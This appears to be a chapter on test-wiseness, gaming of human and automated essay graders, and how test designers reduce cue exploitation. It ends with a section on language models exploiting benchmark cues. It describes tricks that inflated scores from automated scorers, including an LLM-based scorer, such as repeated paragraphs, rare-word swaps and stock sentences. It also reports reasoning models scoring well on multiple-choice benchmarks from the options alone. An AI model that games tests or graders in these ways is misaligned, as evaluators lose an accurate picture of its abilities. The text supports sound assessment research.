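### Strategic approaches to study

Researchers on student learning took up the idea in questionnaires about a "strategic" approach, in which students organise their work to get the highest marks they can. The best-known, the Approaches and Study Skills Inventory for Students, has a subscale for alertness to assessment demands, which covers, for example, whether students keep in mind who will mark an assignment and what that person is likely to be looking for. Other strategic subscales cover organised study and time management, so a student can get a high strategic score by keeping to a timetable,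 without thinking about the examiner. Broad definitions of test-wiseness have the same problem. Only the alertness subscale comes close to measuring what Miller and Parlett saw.

Gibbs and colleagues developed another instrument, the Assessment Experience Questionnaire, partly to study cue-consciousness on a larger scale. According to Joughin, early results supported the claim that assessment affects how students distribute their effort and how much of the syllabus they cover, but left unclear how strong the effect is and whether it varies between students. When 108 education students in Hong Kong answered a Chinese version, they gave contradictory replies about whether assessment let them be selective or forced them to cover everything.

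### What it takes to learn each examiner

Knowing that one professor likes to set questions on contract law doesn't help in another professor's course, but the practice of finding out what each professor likes can still transfer. Unlike a fixed rule, such as choosing the longest option, this practice requires information about each new examiner, from hints, old papers or marked work, early enough to use it. The examiner's preferences must also stay the same from one piece of work to the next.

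Suppose a student can work out an examiner's preferences from the comments on one marked essay, and knowing them adds three marks to each later essay. The student gains nine marks in a course with four essays, but none in a course with one final exam essay and no hints about the examiner. A fixed rule worth one mark on any essay would add only four marks in the first course, but it would also add one in the second.

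Many universities have made this information scarcer. Gibbs and Simpson describe how British courses became shorter and set fewer assignments, with comments sometimes arriving after the exam. Some students throw away the comments they do get if they dislike the grade, and in a survey of 130 students at the University of Strathclyde, 30% said that feedback never helped them to understand. A student might still learn something about an examiner's preferences from a bare mark, but one mark reflects too many things to reveal much about any of them.

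Evidence that individual students keep up the practice from course to course is mostly anecdotal. In the early 1960s the psychiatrist Snyder interviewed students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about what he called the hidden curriculum, the unstated expectations that students have to discover to succeed. One student told him that "you had to filter out what was really important in each course", and that anyone who did this well could do well in all of them. But Joughin notes that Snyder presented only five of the 54 students he interviewed, and that four of the five were outstandingly successful.

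Sociologists working at the University of Kansas at about the same time found that students as a group treated grades as the main thing of value on campus. Their method assumed that students responded collectively, so it could not show whether individuals studied one examiner after another. Later work has paid more attention to individuals. Sambell and McDowell, in *The Construction of the Hidden Curriculum*, found that students generally appeared to understand and adapt to new kinds of assessment, though case studies showed that their responses were not fixed or simple. *Exploring student assessment literacy* (2026) uses 21 final-year undergraduates' accounts of how they had handled coursework throughout university. A more direct test would check whether students who sought hints in one course also sought them in others with different examiners.

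Tailoring work to the examiner may depend on pressure as much as on the student. Gibbs and Simpson quote an oceanography postgraduate who tried to understand a difficult subject and failed the exam. On the second attempt, the student concentrated on passing and got 96%, but still did not understand the subject.

### Features that earn marks on any topic

Large writing tests employ many raters and train them to a common standard so that a candidate's mark does not depend on who reads the essay. Candidates therefore gain little from studying individual raters, but a fixed rule for writing essays becomes more valuable if it suits the common standard.

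Research on e-rater, an essay-scoring program from Educational Testing Service (ETS), shows how similar that standard is across topics. The program measures features such as grammatical errors, organisation, and the length and rarity of the words, and weights them to predict the scores that human raters would give. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) presented a version that could use a single scoring model for all the essay questions in a test.

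Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani later tested whether such a model loses accuracy. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) summarise the study in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*. The GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, had two writing tasks, in which candidates gave their opinion on an issue or criticised an argument. For each prompt, the researchers fitted the generic model to essays on other prompts, leaving out its two measures of topic vocabulary, and compared its scores with a human rater's.

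| Essay task | Prompts | Correlation between two human raters | Rater and generic model | Rater and model fitted to the prompt, with topic vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE issue | 113 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GRE argument | 139 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| TOEFL independent essay | 26 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

A program with no information about the topic thus predicted a rater's score about as well as a second rater did. The researchers concluded that content had not weighed heavily in the human scores. A candidate who could produce the right form could expect to earn marks for it on an unseen prompt. Clear organisation and correct grammar are part of good writing on any topic, so rewarding such features is a flaw only if candidates can produce them without the skill they normally indicate.

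In a timed test, people who write fluently and have more to say usually write more, so essay length is evidence of skill. It stops being evidence when candidates add padding. Research summarised by Wendler and Bridgeman suggests that the automated scorer e-rater tended to overvalue long essays compared with human raters, penalised grammatical errors too little and occasionally gave content too little weight.

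A stock essay structure is harder to classify. An introduction, a paragraph for each reason and phrases such as "on the other hand" help readers follow an argument, and teachers rightly recommend them. But a candidate can also memorise the phrases and insert them where there is no contrast. Rewarding the structure is fair as long as the grader also checks that the essay contains an argument.

ETS researchers use the term "shell language" for memorised framing sentences that are not followed by any analysis. For example, in response to almost any argument prompt, a candidate could write that the argument assumes two cases are alike in every respect, and that this assumption is weak because they also differ in some ways. This becomes a legitimate criticism once the candidate names the differences and explains why they matter.

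Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, tested whether shell language raised GRE scores. They tried out a detection program on more than 200,000 essays, then used it to choose 96 that contained different amounts of shell language. Two highly experienced raters scored these again without the usual time pressure. If shell language had misled the original raters, their scores should have exceeded the new ones by more in essays that contained more of it. The study found no evidence of this. The original scores were higher overall, which suggests that the first raters were somewhat lenient with everyone. Stock sentences do not seem to have fooled these raters much, though a sample of 96 could easily miss a small effect.

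### Attempts to mislead e-rater

*Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) examined how badly an early version of e-rater could go wrong when people set out to mislead it. The researchers invited writing experts to compose essays on four GRE prompts and told them how the program worked, including which words it looked for. They asked each writer for two essays per prompt, one that would score higher than it deserved and one that would score lower, with an explanation of why. Twenty-seven people wrote 63 essays. Two trained readers, who knew the study's general purpose but not each writer's intent, scored the essays on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6.

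The writers expected e-rater to score 30 of the essays too high and 24 too low. They were right about 26 of the first group but only 10 of the second. For the 26 overscored essays, e-rater's score exceeded the readers' average by half a point in six cases, by one to one and a half points in 12, by two to three in five, and by three or more in three. The largest errors were for essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times, or repeated one paragraph with a new first sentence and a few changed words. Rambling or illogical essays also scored too high if they used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

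E-rater had agreed with human raters to within a point on 93% of ordinary essays, but it did so on only about 65% of these. The two human readers agreed with each other to within a point on 92% of them. Some of the difference may have had nothing to do with the writers' tricks, because e-rater seldom gave very high or very low scores at that time and would have scored almost any deliberately bad essay higher than a person would. But this tendency cannot explain errors of three points on a six-point scale, which the repeated paragraphs explain much better.

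Few candidates have an expert's knowledge of a scoring program. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) simulated a strategy that an ordinary candidate might manage. The candidate would write the essay as usual, then spend a few minutes replacing some words with longer, rarer ones, because e-rater used word length and rarity as signs of a good vocabulary. The researchers took real GRE essays on eight prompts and replaced 5% of the words in each, using a list of 701 substitutes. For a 500-word essay, a candidate would have to memorise about 25.

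Most essays gained nothing when the 2009 version of e-rater scored them again. Low-scoring essays had a 10% to 15% chance of rising by a point or more, while some higher-scoring ones had almost a 30% chance of losing a point. The same rule could hurt strong writers even if it helped weak ones. A wide vocabulary is a legitimate part of good writing, but word length is only a rough sign of it, and students can use long words from a memorised list without having a wide vocabulary.

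Critics of machine scoring wrote the BABEL generator, a program that turned one to three words into an essay of gibberish. Four scoring engines, including e-rater, gave its essays high scores. On the real GRE, such an essay would have gained much less. Wendler and Bridgeman explain that ETS used e-rater only to check the human rater. If the two scores disagreed, a second person read the essay, and the final score came from the human raters alone. Later versions of e-rater also flagged essays with repeated text and sent them to people.

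### Scoring programs in 2025 and 2026

In these studies, e-rater relied on features its designers had chosen by hand. Some newer scorers use large language models, which can assess whether a response contains a particular idea, and at least one resists the old tricks well. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a scorer that combines GPT-5 models with a simple statistical model. The test it scores is meant to measure personal and professional skills by asking students how they would handle difficult situations, such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real responses and rescored them on the test's scale of 1 to 5.

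| Text added to each response | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the response | 107 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence promising a respectful, non-judgmental approach | 66 | 3.28 |

Repeating the text, the most effective trick against e-rater in 2001, now lowered the score. This change is recent, since Walsh and Ivan cite a test of an earlier scorer, also based on a neural network, in which duplicating a response raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Only the stock sentence promising to be respectful raised scores, and only slightly. Scores were also less spread out with it added, which would happen if the weakest responses gained the most. Someone who is good at handling conflict might well make that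 promise, so it is reasonable for the idea to raise a score. The scoring is flawed because a candidate can memorise the sentence and attach it to every answer.

Spelling mistakes also hardly changed the scores, even when the researchers had randomly altered nearly a third of the characters. That would be a serious fault in a test of written English, but this test measures how people deal with colleagues, so its designers didn't want spelling to affect the results. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the scorer, and they tried only tricks they had thought of in advance. Candidates with a lot at stake will look for others.

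Candidates for the Pearson Test of English, whose results affect university admission, jobs and residence permits, have written essays for the marking scheme. In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) describe the essay templates that coaching companies and social media influencers promote for the test. A template is a nearly complete essay, full of advanced vocabulary and connecting phrases, with gaps for a few words from the prompt. It has the surface features of a good essay, so a person who reads only one may not recognize it as a template. Samant and colleagues found that raters often gave a template the benefit of the doubt the first time and became suspicious only when they saw nearly the same wording again.

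Pearson therefore added a program that measures how much of an essay matches known templates or copies the prompt. In a trial on 106 essays, it caught 32 of the 55 that experts had judged heavily templated and wrongly flagged none of the others. After each new version of the detector, the share of essays it flagged in real tests jumped, then fell over the following months. The researchers inspected recent essays and online forums and found that candidates had moved to new templates and that influencers were telling followers the "algorithm had changed".

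When one scoring program marks every candidate, its quirks are worth publishing. Each template was a fixed rule that worked on many prompts until Pearson recognised it, and then coaches and candidates went back to working out what the program would accept. This is better evidence than the student interviews that the practice of studying a grader can continue after any particular trick stops working. But a community did the studying, and most candidates probably only had to watch a video. Pearson has also kept its detection rates secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many candidates switched to new templates or how well those templates scored.

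Samant and colleagues report that online videos increasingly warn candidates that a template alone will not earn a high score. The videos advise them to write about the topic, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and avoid mistakes in what they add. Candidates who follow this advice are still writing for the scoring program, but they have to do much of what the test requires.

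## How test designers made test-wiseness pay less

The value of a cue to a candidate depends on how many items carry it, how well it points to the key and how many marks a right answer earns. As a rough formula:

*payoff = unknown items with the cue × increase in the chance of a right answer × marks for a right answer*

A student who could cut 20 unknown items from four options to two would gain five marks on average (20 items × 0.25 greater chance of guessing correctly × 1 mark per item). Test designers have tried to reduce each of these numbers. They have also tried teaching useful strategies to all candidates, which keeps the gain the same but stops it from giving some candidates an advantage over others.

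### Rules for writing items

Most item-writing rules are meant to make cues to the answer rarer. In 1989 Haladyna and Downing surveyed 46 textbooks and other authorities, and in 2002, with Rodriguez, they published a revised list of 31 guidelines. Under these guidelines, writers should keep the options about equal in length, fit each one to the grammar of the stem, avoid words such as "always" and "never", leave out absurd options, and base distractors on mistakes students really make. The US National Board of Medical Examiners, which produces licensing exams for doctors, publishes a similar guide for writers of medical questions.

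Some cues are easy to remove once a writer knows to look for them. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* (Al-Faris, Alorainy and colleagues, 2010) gives an item that asks for the easiest way to get an update on medical information. The options are books, medical journals, guidelines, the internet and newspapers. The stem ends in "is", so only the singular option, "the internet", fits. Changing the others to "a textbook", "a medical journal" and so on removes the cue without changing the question.

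To remove other cues, the writer has to find new distractors. In another of their examples, a patient has abdominal pain and vomiting, and students have to choose the expected blood result. Three of the five options are low, high and normal blood sugar. Every patient has one of these, so if the item has a single right answer, the other two options must be wrong. A student who notices this has a one in three chance of guessing correctly instead of one in five. To repair the item, the writer has to replace one of the three with a different result that a half-informed student might expect.

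Textbook authors agree on many of these rules, but the experimental evidence for them is weaker than that agreement suggests. In their Adelaide experiment, for instance, Pham and colleagues found that negatively phrased stems made items easier, although the usual objection to such stems is that they confuse people. A writer who follows every rule will probably produce clearer items, but nobody can tell from the number of broken rules how many marks a test-wise candidate will gain.

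The 2002 guidelines also relaxed an old convention that had encouraged bad distractors. They advised writers to produce as many plausible options as they could, but said three are usually enough. Rodriguez later combined the results of many experiments and found that dropping the least effective distractor made little difference to how hard items were, which makes sense if hardly anyone chose it. Suppose one of four options is absurd. A candidate who spots this and guesses among the other three is right a third of the time, while one who guesses among all four is right a quarter of the time. If the writer deletes the absurd option, both are right a third of the time, so the test-wise candidate no longer has an advantage.

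### Training and review

Many people who write exam questions have never studied the rules. *The Prevalence of Item Construction Flaws in Medical School Examinations* (2017) cites research by Jozefowicz and colleagues showing that medical schools do not routinely train their teachers to write multiple-choice questions. The researchers rated questions from the in-house exams of three American schools on a five-point scale. Questions by NBME-trained writers averaged 4.24, and those by writers with no formal training averaged 2.03.

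That is a very large difference, but training may not account for all of it. The comparison was not an experiment, and teachers who care about exams may be more likely to attend a workshop on writing them. The ratings also measured overall quality, so they don't show how many usable cues the training removed.

*Identification of technical item flaws leads to improvement of the quality* (Khan, Danish and colleagues, 2013) describes how a medical college in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, tracked its questions over three years. A three-member committee used NBME's guidelines to check the items that teachers submitted for the final exams.

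| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items submitted | 850 | 1,500 | 2,150 |
| Flaws that help test-wise students | 21% | 11% | 7% |
| Flaws that add irrelevant difficulty | 40% | 22% | 11% |
| All flaws, including spelling and punctuation | 67% | 36% | 21% |

The teachers had already received training by 2009, when two-thirds of their items were flawed. Khan and colleagues attribute the later improvement to practice and feedback. But they had no comparison group, and the exams covered one class in 2009, two in 2010 and three in 2011, so the mix of teachers and subjects probably changed. The number of flaws that help test-wise students fell only from 180 to 155, much less than the percentage did, because the college was using far more questions. Khan and colleagues counted flaws in the items as teachers submitted them, so any that the committee corrected before the exam would not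 have helped students.

Researchers at the University of North Dakota's medical school tested the effect of revision more directly. They started with exam items that had been too easy, too hard or poor at distinguishing strong students from weak ones, rewrote 21 of them to remove flaws, and left another 23 unchanged. The next year's students got 85% of the rewritten items right, about the same as the 86% the previous year's students got on the originals. But the rewritten items were better at picking out students who did well overall. The average correlation between success on an item and total exam score rose from 0.05 to 0.19 for the rewritten items, and from 0.05 to 0.06 for the unchanged ones. The researchers had also turned 14 of the 21 from questions about facts into questions about applying them, which could explain much of the improvement.

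Despite the rules, flawed items remain common. Yang cites a 1991 study by Hughes and colleagues in which about 75% of teacher-made or publisher-supplied tests contained items susceptible to test-wiseness. Khan and colleagues cite flaw rates of 46% for items in nursing exams and 75% for items in publishers' question banks for accounting teachers. These figures include both flaws that hint at the answer and flaws that confuse test-takers, as do Rush and colleagues' counts from the veterinary exams.

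One reason is lack of time. Khan and colleagues note that teachers often write and assemble important exams at the last moment. Once half a dozen lecturers have sent in their items, little time is left to review them. NBME can do much more. Its staff have worked with hundreds of committees that write or review items and have run workshops for thousands of item writers.

Large testing organisations also try out new items before counting them towards candidates' scores. Some forms of the TOEFL that Yang studied contained 60 to 80 extra, unscored items. These trials show which items nearly everyone gets right, and which ones weak candidates get right as often as strong ones. They don't show how candidates found the right answer, so an item that test-wise candidates can narrow to two options may pass if those candidates also tend to know more English.

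### Balanced answer keys and how to beat them

Item writers tend to put the right answer in the middle, and test makers have usually corrected this by balancing the answer key. They move the right answers around until each position has about the same number. A test-taker who guesses B or C then does about as well as one who guesses at random. Of the 46 sources that Haladyna and Downing surveyed in 1989, 38 discussed balancing and 37 recommended it. Millman and Greene wrote that such rules "make sense regardless of the outcome of empirical studies".

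Bar-Hillel and Attali showed that this common sense was wrong. Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation, which makes the country's university entrance test, had secret rules for placing the correct answers in its four-option tests. In a section of 25 questions, each position had to hold the correct answer four to nine times. No position could be correct more than three times in a row or go unused for about half the section. The sequence also had to look random, with a few short runs of the same position. Only about 17% of truly random sequences would have met these requirements.

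A balanced answer key gives candidates information about the questions they can't answer. Suppose a section has 12 four-option items, and the test maker has put the correct answer in each position exactly three times. A candidate is sure of nine answers, which are A three times, B three times, C twice and D once. The three missing answers must be one C and two Ds. By choosing D for all three, the candidate gets two right without reading the questions. Blind guessing would get 0.75 right on average.

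Real test makers balance their answer keys less strictly, so a candidate can't be certain. Bar-Hillel and Attali called the practical version the underdog strategy. The candidate answers every question they can, counts how often each position appears among those answers, and chooses the rarest position for all the remaining questions.

To find out whether the strategy would work on the SAT, they examined the keys of ten real tests that the College Board, which owns the SAT, had published. The tests had 1,280 questions in total, mostly with five options. A random key of that length would be expected to have seven or eight runs of at least four correct answers in the same position, but these keys had none. Neighbouring five-option questions had their correct answers in the same position 16% of the time, instead of the expected 20%. In all 30 of the shorter sections, every position was correct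 at least once, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. A random process would almost never produce such keys, though the makers of the SAT had never admitted to balancing them.

Bar-Hillel and Attali then simulated 10,000 candidates at each of nine levels of knowledge. Their estimates account for the quarter-point the SAT deducted for each wrong answer at the time.

| Share of answers known | Chance that an underdog guess is right, whole test | Raw marks gained, verbal section | Points gained on the verbal scale of 200 to 800 |
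|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 1.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 25% | 2.4 | 14 |
| 50% | 27% | 2.7 | 14 |
| 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 16 |
| 90% | 33% | 1.2 | 13 |

Candidates who know more can tell more accurately which answer position has been correct least often, but they have fewer questions left to use this on. The gain in raw marks is therefore largest for candidates in the middle of the range. The gain in SAT points varies less, from 10 to 16, because a raw mark is worth more points near the top and bottom of the scale. This gain is somewhat larger than the estimated effect of a coaching course on the verbal section.

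The simulation gives the strategy nearly ideal conditions, so real candidates would probably gain less from it. The simulated candidates were right about every answer they thought they knew and had no idea about the rest. Real candidates include some wrong answers when they count which position is rarest, and they would sometimes do better by eliminating an option than by following the count.

Few people seem to have used the strategy. Bar-Hillel and Attali found no mention of it in coaching guides, preparation courses or lists of test-wiseness strategies, including the 1965 taxonomy by Millman, Bishop and Ebel. But one of their colleagues, a mathematics professor, admitted to using a version of it on the way to a perfect SAT math score. Balancing had replaced a crude cue that anyone might notice with a faint one that almost nobody knew about, and it relied on secrecy to keep the new cue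 obscure.

Random placement removes both cues. If a computer chooses each position at random, the nine known answers in the earlier example give no information about the other three. D still has a one-in-four chance of being right on each, even though it has come up only once. A candidate who expects it to catch up is making the gambler's mistake of thinking that a coin is due to land heads. This mistake doesn't lower the candidate's expected score, because every way of guessing does equally well against a random key. The test maker can therefore announce that the key is random, whereas announcing that a key is balanced would defeat the purpose of balancing it.

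A random key will sometimes contain a long run, and test makers worry that candidates will abandon a correct answer because they doubt that the key would have five Cs in a row. Bar-Hillel and Attali tested this and found that candidates hardly ever did. On real exams, many candidates chose the same letter more than three times in a row, even though the key never contained a run that long. The Israeli institute adopted random placement in 1999 because of their work.

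The 2022 review *Does the Response Options Placement Provide Clues to the Correct Answers* found that correct answers were unevenly spread across option positions, and that writers often failed to put options in a logical order, such as numerical or alphabetical, when the options allowed it. Al-Faris and colleagues recommend such an order partly because it eliminates human bias. Alphabetical order should do this fairly well, since an answer's spelling seldom has anything to do with whether it is right. Numerical order may not, because a writer who thinks of one wrong number below the right one and another above it will still have the right answer in the middle after sorting.

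### Penalties for wrong answers

The SAT's penalty did not prevent the underdog strategy from paying. A guess that is right 27% of the time gains 0.27 marks on average and loses a quarter of 0.73, so it is still worth about 0.09. The penalty had a narrower purpose, which was to make blind guessing worthless. Measurement researchers call this formula scoring, or correction for guessing:

*S = R − W/(k − 1)*

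The score is S = R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers and k the number of options per item. Questions left blank count as neither right nor wrong. With five options, each wrong answer subtracts a quarter of a mark. Someone who guesses blindly on five questions will, on average, get one right and four wrong, for a score of 1 − 4/4 = 0.

On a five-option question with a quarter-mark penalty for a wrong answer, a candidate who can rule out one option has a one in four chance of guessing right. The average gain from guessing is then 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/4), or 1/16 of a mark. The gain rises quickly as the candidate rules out more options.

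| Options still in play, of five | Average marks from a guess, no penalty | Average marks from a guess, quarter-mark penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The penalty removes the reward for blind guessing but not the reward for using cues. Without a penalty, a candidate who rules out one option and guesses among the other four gains an average of 0.05 marks over one who guesses among all five. With the penalty, the gain is 0.0625. It is larger only because the penalty widens the gaps between all scores by the same proportion when candidates answer every question. If two candidates answer all 100 questions on a test and get 60 and 70 right, their scores become 50 and 62.5. Their order is the same, and so is the share of the difference between them that comes from cues.

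Formula scoring can therefore change candidates' ranking only if some of them leave questions blank. Suppose two candidates know the same amount and can each rule out two of the five options on 24 questions. One guesses on all of them and gains four marks on average. The other sees a warning about wrong answers, leaves the questions blank and gains nothing. The four-mark gap comes from a difference in willingness to take risks or in understanding of the scoring rule. The penalty was supposed to reduce construct-irrelevant differences of this kind.

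Some groups of candidates are more cautious than others. Coffman and Klinowski reported in 2020 that women had been skipping more questions than men on Chile's university entrance exam, and that removing the penalty for wrong answers reduced this gap by 70%. The change also narrowed the difference between men's and women's scores, mainly among high performers. Scores had evidently depended in part on how people responded to the threat of losing marks.

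The College Board dropped the SAT's penalty for wrong answers in 2016, and presented the change as a way to encourage students to give their best answer to every question. The new test also had four options per question instead of five. A blind guess now earns a quarter of a mark on average, so guessing makes scores a little noisier, and leaving a question blank lowers a candidate's expected score. Candidates no longer have to judge whether they know enough to make a guess worthwhile. The best strategy is always to answer, and the test maker can explain this to everyone in one sentence.

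Some candidates don't act on such a sentence, like the low scorers who left items blank on the TOEFL. Removing the penalty for wrong answers makes more marks depend on knowing when to guess, but it also makes that knowledge much easier to acquire. Whether scores become fairer depends on how many candidates still leave items blank.

### Dropping item types that respond to coaching

Test makers can also withdraw a whole type of question if people improve at it too quickly. If a test measures an ability that develops over years, scores should not rise much after a few hours of preparation. The best-documented case is the GRE, which in 1977 added an analytical ability section with three item types, called analysis of explanations, logical diagrams and analytical reasoning.

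Swinton and Powers (1982), in *A Study of the Effects of Special Preparation on GRE Analytical Scores*, gave a short course to volunteers at a large university in the eastern United States and compared their scores with those of all the other candidates who took the test there on the same day. The course appeared to add about 66 points on a scale of 200 to 800, after adjusting for differences in verbal and quantitative scores. The improvement came from only two of the three item types.

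Volunteers may be unusually motivated, so Powers and Swinton followed up with an experiment, reported in *Effects of Self-Study of Test Familiarization Materials for the Analytical Section* (1982). They mailed practice tests, explanations and suggested strategies to random samples of candidates four to five weeks before the exam. Candidates who received the materials and encouragement to use them gained about 53 points from roughly four hours of work at home. The gains again came from the analysis of explanations and logical diagrams questions, while scores on analytical reasoning questions hardly changed.

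Commercial and other coaching showed the same pattern. *Effects of Coaching on GRE Aptitude Test Scores* (1983) used a large, representative sample of people who took the GRE in June 1980. People who attended longer coaching programmes tended to have higher analytical scores, with the difference coming from the same two item types. The amount of coaching was not significantly related to verbal or quantitative scores.

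The GRE's governing board removed both item types in 1981. This reduced how much preparation could raise scores and, unlike repairing a single item, did not require anyone to work out exactly what candidates had learned. Later research by Powers suggested that practice raises scores more on item types with complicated directions. If so, much of the gain may have come from understanding the directions rather than exploiting a flaw. Coached candidates' scores would then have been about right, and unprepared candidates' scores too low.

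Test makers at ETS also developed a way to catch such item types before using them. They put a few items of a new type early in a trial test and more of the same type later. If candidates did noticeably better on the later ones, familiarity with the format alone was enough to raise scores, and coaching would presumably raise them further. A large improvement was enough reason to reject the new type. This check is easy to run, but it measures only what people pick up within a few hours and without a teacher, so it could miss a trick that a coach needs weeks to discover.

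### Telling every candidate

The researchers who ran the GRE experiments were fairly optimistic about preparing everybody instead. Four hours with posted materials had worked almost as well as the course and cost far less than commercial coaching, but the board preferred to remove the items.

Some evidence favours the researchers' view. *Effects of test preparation on the validity of a graduate admissions test* reanalysed the data from the posted materials to see whether preparation had made analytical scores more or less informative. The candidates fell into ten groups that had prepared in different ways. In groups that had spent more time preparing, analytical scores tended to agree better with grades from the last two years of university. The correlation between a group's average preparation time and this agreement was 0.70. With only ten groups the estimate is uncertain, but it counts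 against the fear that coaching makes scores meaningless. It is also more encouraging than Romberg's experiment with fourth-graders, where training made little difference to how well test scores matched teachers' marks.

The College Board tried something similar on the SAT with a free booklet, *Taking the SAT*, which explained the test and gave advice on strategy, a review of mathematics and a full practice test. Powers and Alderman sent an early version to a random group of students and compared them with students who did not get it. Students who got the booklet knew more about matters such as when to guess, felt less anxious and were more confident. Their mathematics scores rose by about eight points, and their verbal scores did not change significantly. When most students already know the basics of a test, an official guide evidently leaves them little more to gain.

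Even so, giving the guide to everyone can't make candidates equally test-wise, because some will study it for weeks and others will never open it. But a student whose family can't pay for a course at least has access to the same advice, and coaches have less to sell that isn't already free.

The 1999 edition of AERA's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* required those running a test to explain certain strategies to every candidate beforehand. These were strategies that had nothing to do with the test's subject but were found to affect scores significantly. The 2014 edition has since replaced it, and the three associations that sponsor the *Standards* recommend using the newer edition.

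The current edition words the duty more broadly. AERA, APA and NCME's *Estándares para Pruebas Educativas y Psicológicas* (2018), its official Spanish translation, states that if any information about a test's content and purpose is available to one candidate beforehand, all should be able to get it free and in accessible formats. Candidates should also learn as much about the test and its scoring as is compatible with getting valid answers. The commentary adds that they should receive general guidance on test-taking strategy, including time limits and whether to leave answers blank. For a computer-based test, they should be able to practise with its tools before it begins.

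The commentary also accepts some inequality. An employer may train its own staff in the skills a promotion test measures without offering the training to outside applicants, and one teacher may coach a topic that another neglects. A separate code from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), one of the three associations, makes informing test takers one of its four main areas (*Code of Fair Testing Practices*, 2025). The *Standards* may also change further. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (2025), NCME members asked for more on technology, including AI and automated methods.

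Disclosure suits some strategies much better than others. A test maker can tell everyone to watch the clock and answer every question, but could hardly print "when in doubt, choose the longest option" in the official guide, because the obvious response would be that the test maker should shorten the option. Bar-Hillel and Attali similarly argued that once people knew how to exploit balanced answer keys, test makers had a compelling reason to stop using them. A duty to publish useful strategies gives test makers a reason to remove the cues behind any strategy they would be embarrassed to publish, though it has no effect on cues they haven't noticed.

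### Making tests less predictable

All these remedies concern what an individual candidate does with a test. When schools or teachers are held accountable for their students' results, they may study the test on their students' behalf. They can look through past papers to see which topics come up and in what form, and spend lessons on those. Students can then gain marks from the test maker's habits without having noticed any themselves.

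Daniel Koretz and colleagues have studied the result, which they call score inflation, where scores rise by more than students' knowledge of the subject. In a 1991 study, they looked at a large school district that had switched from one commercial achievement test to another. In the first year, third-graders' average mathematics score fell by about half a school year. Within four years it had climbed back to where it had been under the old test. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of third-graders whose teachers had not been preparing them for it. They scored about half a school year below earlier classes. Scores had risen on the new test and fallen on the old one, although both were meant to measure third-grade mathematics.

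Kentucky showed a similar gap in the 1990s, after the state began to reward and penalise schools according to their results. Koretz and Barron compared the state's test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test which had no consequences for schools. Between 1992 and 1996, gains in mathematics were roughly four times as large on the state test as on the federal one.

A second test is an imperfect check. It may cover somewhat different topics, in which case part of the gap reflects what schools chose to teach rather than a false picture of what students learned. Students may also try less hard when nothing depends on the result, although this would affect a comparison of gains only if their effort changed over time. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed in 2010 that test makers add audit items to the main test. These items measure the same knowledge as the regular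 items but avoid the features that have made those items predictable.

Suppose a state's exam tests Pythagoras's theorem every year, always with a triangle whose sides are 3, 4 and 5 or 5, 12 and 13. A teacher who notices this can have the class memorise both sets of numbers. Students who see 5 and 12 will then write 13 without knowing that the squares of the two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest. An audit item might give the shorter sides as 8 and 15. Students who know the theorem can work out that the longest side is 17, but memorising the usual triangles won't help.

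The designers would compare changes over time, because one kind of item may be harder than the other. If success on the regular items rose from 50% to 70% over several years and success on equally relevant audit items rose from 45% to 50%, only about a quarter of the improvement would have carried over to the less familiar form. They could also compare schools. If the gap between regular and audit items is much larger at one school than elsewhere, with students doing better on the regular items, that school has probably been teaching the test's predictable patterns.

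Audit items detect score inflation but don't prevent it. To prevent it, test makers would have to vary the regular items in the same way, so that learning the subject became the most efficient way to prepare. Each audit item also stops being useful once teachers add it to their practice sheets, so somebody has to keep writing new ones. Test makers also have a good reason to keep exams similar from year to year, because they repeat some items, or use very similar ones, to help judge whether one year's exam was harder than the last. Changing too much at once would make coaching less useful, but it would also make this year's scores harder to compare with last year's.

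## What AI models do with flawed tests and imperfect graders

Developers compare AI models largely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and some take their items from exams written for students. Researchers can therefore show a model the options without the question, as Smith did with adults, and count how often it picks the correct answer.

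### Answering from the options alone

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave 27 language models the answer options from 15 benchmarks without the questions. The weakest of the reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer, did better than the strongest of the other models. The best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 percentage points above chance. On PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks with two options per item, all but one of the reasoning models got more than 80% right.

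Raman and colleagues also measured how much the options help a model that can see the question. They compared its multiple-choice score with its score when it had to produce the answer itself, allowing for lucky guesses:

*gain from options = multiple-choice score − (free-answer score + share of free answers that were wrong ÷ number of options)*

Suppose a model can answer 60% of four-option questions without seeing the options. Blind guessing on the other 40% would raise its score to 70%. If it scores 90% with the options, 20 points of the gain can't be explained by blind guessing. Before correcting for such guessing, models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options than without them. Nearly every model still showed some gain after the correction.

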